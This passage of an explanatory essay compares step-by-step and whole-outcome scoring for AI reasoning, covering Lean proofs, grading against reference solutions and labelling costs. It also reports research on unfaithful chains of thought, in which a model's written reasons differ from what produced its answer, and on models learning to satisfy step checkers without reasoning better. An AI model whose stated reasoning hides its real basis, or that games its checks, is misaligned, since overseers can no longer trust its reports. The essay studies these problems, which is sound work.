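In a formal proof, no step adds error, because Lean rejects steps that are only roughly right. Steps in forecasts and policy advice can't be checked this strictly. Most of the evidence for step checking comes from mathematics, where results are also unusually easy to check, so it is weak evidence about the tasks for which Stuhlmüller and Byun most want step checking. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which presents Lightman and colleagues' results, acknowledges that it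 is unknown how far the results apply beyond mathematics. Still, when nobody can check the outcome, imperfect step checks are the only checks available.

### Finding and repairing a mistake

Step scores can also show what to fix. Xie and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to verify a whole written proof in Lean doesn't show whether the argument, the translation or the prover was at fault. They cite MA-ProofBench, a test in mathematical analysis. Several models wrote many ordinary-language proofs for it that were judged fully correct, but the same models proved almost none of those problems in Lean, even though experts had reviewed the formal statements. Many failures came from invented library names and unfinished proofs. A model that gets feedback on each step as it writes can also fix a bad inference before later steps depend on it.

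The first error in a solution is not always the one that makes the final answer wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes how annotators labelled physics solutions by marking the earliest false step, even if the solver later repaired it. In one example, a body starts at height R, but step 2 gives the height as 2R. Step 7 contains an unrelated mistake that determines the numerical answer. The annotators mark step 2, but correcting only that step would leave the answer wrong.

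Finding the step that changed the answer takes an experiment. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model restart its solution 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. In one geometry solution, the model raised the possibility of a mistake in two steps that read almost alike. The first made no difference. In the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%.

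### When the whole proof has passed

If Lean accepts a complete proof, it has already checked every inference, so a separate step score can't make the theorem more certain. Matching a final answer to an answer key also gives an outcome score, but this is much weaker evidence because it doesn't check the inferences behind the answer.

About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 came with some Lean code. When that code states and proves the paper's main theorem, mathematicians can accept the theorem without grading the written steps. Xena notes that the three papers OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Three papers are weak evidence, but proof checkers catch this kind of mistake.

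Some formal proofs are also far too long for people to grade. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that it compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

But someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

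More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, so whole-proof checking can't help with those either. Readers have to check them step by step.

### A better route than the reference

An evaluator who compares a model's steps with one known solution may mark down a better solution. In 2026, an amateur named Price gave GPT-5.4 a problem posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on it began with "a standard sequence of moves". He said that people had made "a slight wrong turn at move one", a remark also quoted in Futurism's *It Adds Up*. The model instead used a formula well known in related fields. Physics World reports that this led to a correct proof in less than a page. A grader who treated the standard opening as the reference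 would have marked the successful proof down from its first line.

A benchmark called StepSTEM shows how large the effect on scores can be. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) describes its 283 graduate-level science problems, each with a diagram. Reference solutions contain both text and images, and the process score measures how closely a model's solution matches them. The table shows two of the models:

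| Model | Correct text answers | Process score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (writes text only) | 38.3% | 38.1 |
| Janus-Pro (can also draw) | 0.4% | 41.0 |

Janus-Pro answered one of 269 questions correctly but got a higher process score than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often found the correct answer, but it received zero for every visual step because it produced no images.

The usual remedy is to allow more than one route. StepSTEM compares a solution with every reference solution and keeps the best score, but 211 of its problems have only one reference. *RefGrader* (2025) groups the known solutions by similarity and matches a proof to one of the groups before grading. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) allow credit for a different step if it serves the same logical purpose as one in the marking scheme. These methods help least with a new approach like the Erdős proof,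 which may have no counterpart among the known solutions.

Grading without a reference can inflate the scores of poor proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a language-model grader with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the grader gave a higher score in over 60% of cases and overrated poor proofs, those with scores of 0 to 2, by 1.7 points on average. With them, it scored good proofs 0.8 points higher on average. In the ReasoningMath-Plus study, by contrast, a judge agreed better with people when it did not have a list of necessary claims. So references often help, but an evaluator should test them on unusual correct solutions before relying on them.

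Lean accepts any valid proof of a step goal, but the goals still follow one author's route to the theorem, so a model with a better route can't use it. This is a good reason to report whole-proof success alongside step scores.

### Methods that people would not have chosen

Scoring outcomes can reveal methods that a human supervisor would have rejected. Stuhlmüller and Byun largely concede this. They write that training a whole system for its final result can almost always improve any single measure, and that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that this approach later outperformed.

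One example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules. The network that looks like its model of the game is trained only to help predict good moves, so people may not be able to make sense of what it represents.

Outcome scoring needs many results to test against. A game of Go soon has a winner, but a 30-year forecast can't be scored for 30 years. One reader of Ought's post says that a system trained only on outcomes may behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. Another doubts that developers will keep the steps understandable if less understandable steps produce better results.

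In mathematics, an evaluator can use both step scores and outcome scores. A model can find a proof by any method, however strange, and Lean or a human reader can then check every step of it. The objection is much stronger when a decision, such as a move in Go, comes with no separate justification to check.

### What finer grading costs

Du and colleagues' method needs 50 new continuations for every step. The small models they studied write solutions with dozens of steps, and sometimes more than 100. With extended reasoning turned on, a solution can exceed 1,000 steps, which would take more than 50,000 continuations. Human labeling is also slow, taking about 16 minutes per step in Hard2Verify.

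Step labels carry more information than outcome labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that learning to check 20-step solutions takes about 6.7 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, and about 21.7 times as many for 100-step solutions. The ratio is roughly n / ln n, where n is the number of steps.

These savings don't necessarily make step labels cheaper, because each example now needs n labels instead of one. If a step label costs as much as an outcome label, the total cost is about ln n times as high, or about three times as high for 20 steps. At that length, step labels would save money only if each cost less than a third as much as an outcome label. Labels from an automatic checker might be that cheap, but labels from expert annotators probably would not be. The estimate also assumes that the solutions contain no redundant steps. Where nobody can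 confirm this, *The Deterministic Horizon* treats outcome labels as equally efficient, in line with Jia and colleagues' theorem.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers labelling only every kth step. With k = 5, a 20-step solution needs four labels instead of 20, but a mistake between the labelled steps may go unnoticed. For evaluation, it is often simpler to score every outcome and examine the steps in a random sample of solutions, including some that passed.

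### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A more basic objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. The steps in a trace can be valid or invalid whether or not the trace is faithful.

Some unfaithful traces are easy to recognize. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each explanation can look sensible, but at least one of the answers is wrong, and something other than the stated reasons probably influenced it.

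*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes replacing a claim in the trace with its negation and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the claim was irrelevant to the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar experiment on three small models. They took solutions with correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

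The corruptions differed between these tests, so Jia and Mu also changed only numbers in both easy and hard problems. On a difficult arithmetic task, 64.5% of the answers became wrong, about 16 times the rate on the word problems. This suggests that models depend more on their written steps when the task is hard for them.

A correct answer after a corrupted step doesn't show that the original step was useless, because the model may have corrected the error, as a careful person might fix a wrong number in their notes by going back to the question. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases where the model silently ignored the error, but the classification depended heavily on the instructions they gave the language model that sorted the responses.

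Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. A separate language model tried to do the same from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was smaller:

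| Difference between the probe's and the reader's rate of improvement | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means the text and the probe gained information about the answer at similar rates. DeepSeek-R1's traces on the science questions have a value very near zero, but GPT-OSS 120B's do not, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee an informative trace. On MMLU-Redux, the probes predicted the answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. As models improve and more tasks become easy for them, their traces may therefore reveal less about how they reach their answers.

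Reading a trace is also a poor way to find its important steps. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict which steps had changed the chance of reaching the final answer. When they checked the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55–60% of the ratings were right for solutions with wrong answers, but only 8–16% for solutions with correct answers. The solutions came from a small model, so the figures may differ for other models. A step can also be necessary without changing the chance of reaching the final answer, if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway.

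Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure faithfulness and improve it where it is imperfect, rather than give up on step-level evaluation. They also cite work arguing that some tests are too strict because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it. Faithfulness and correctness also seem largely separate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a trace was and whether its answer was right.

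How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. A valid proof establishes its theorem regardless of how the model found it, so unfaithfulness does not weaken a step score from Lean. Unfaithfulness is a serious problem for oversight, because a supervisor may approve the written reasons while the system acts on others. One way to reduce the risk is to make the steps part of the system, as in the literature review. If the system removes a rejected study before combining the rest, the rejection affects the answer. The reasoning within each step may still be unfaithful.

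Training can make the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. If that happens, the model's steps become less informative.

### Matching the score to the claim

Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that an outcome score shows that a system completed a task, while a process score shows that the steps it wrote were good. Neither shows whether the system would change its reasoning if the problem or the evidence changed.

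Kim and Kim propose testing systems on pairs of related problems. In the proof that 2ab ≤ a² + b², replacing a and b with x and y should make no difference. Changing 2ab to 3ab should make a large difference, because the new statement is false when a and b are both 1. A model that had merely memorized the proof might still write that a² − 3ab + b² = (a − b)². Kim and Kim also suggest introducing new evidence partway through a task and comparing the result with that of a run given irrelevant information. Both runs should have the same computing budget, so that a better answer doesn't just reflect extra attempts. Kim and Kim do not compare a wide range of models on these proposed tests.

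A developer can also combine the two scores in training. *StructReward* (2026), a method for problems with images, gives credit for steps only if the final answer is right. If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for correct formatting. A right answer earns up to 0.35 without any step credit and about 1.21 with full credit. This rule prevents a model from offsetting wrong answers with good-looking steps, but the steps provide no signal when every attempt fails.

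| Purpose | Suitable score | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a result | Acceptance of the whole proof by a proof checker, or expert review of each step if there is no formal proof | The checker has already examined every inference | The formal statement or its definitions may not mean what readers think |
| Ranking models | Success on whole tasks, with step scores added if most models score near zero | Models with equal step scores can differ widely on whole proofs, as GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did in ProofGap | The ranking may depend on the number of attempts and the token limit |
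| Locating a weakness | Step scores, separated by topic and type of failure | A failed whole proof doesn't show what went wrong | The first error may not be the cause, or the fault may lie in the translation or the prover |
| Overseeing reasoning | Step checks, combined with tests that change a step or the evidence | The outcome may be unavailable, or arrive too late | The written steps may not drive the decision, or may add up to a bad result |
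| Training | Outcome rewards, with step rewards where a reliable checker exists | Outcome labels are usually cheaper, but they also reward right answers with invalid steps | The model may learn to satisfy the step checker without reasoning better |
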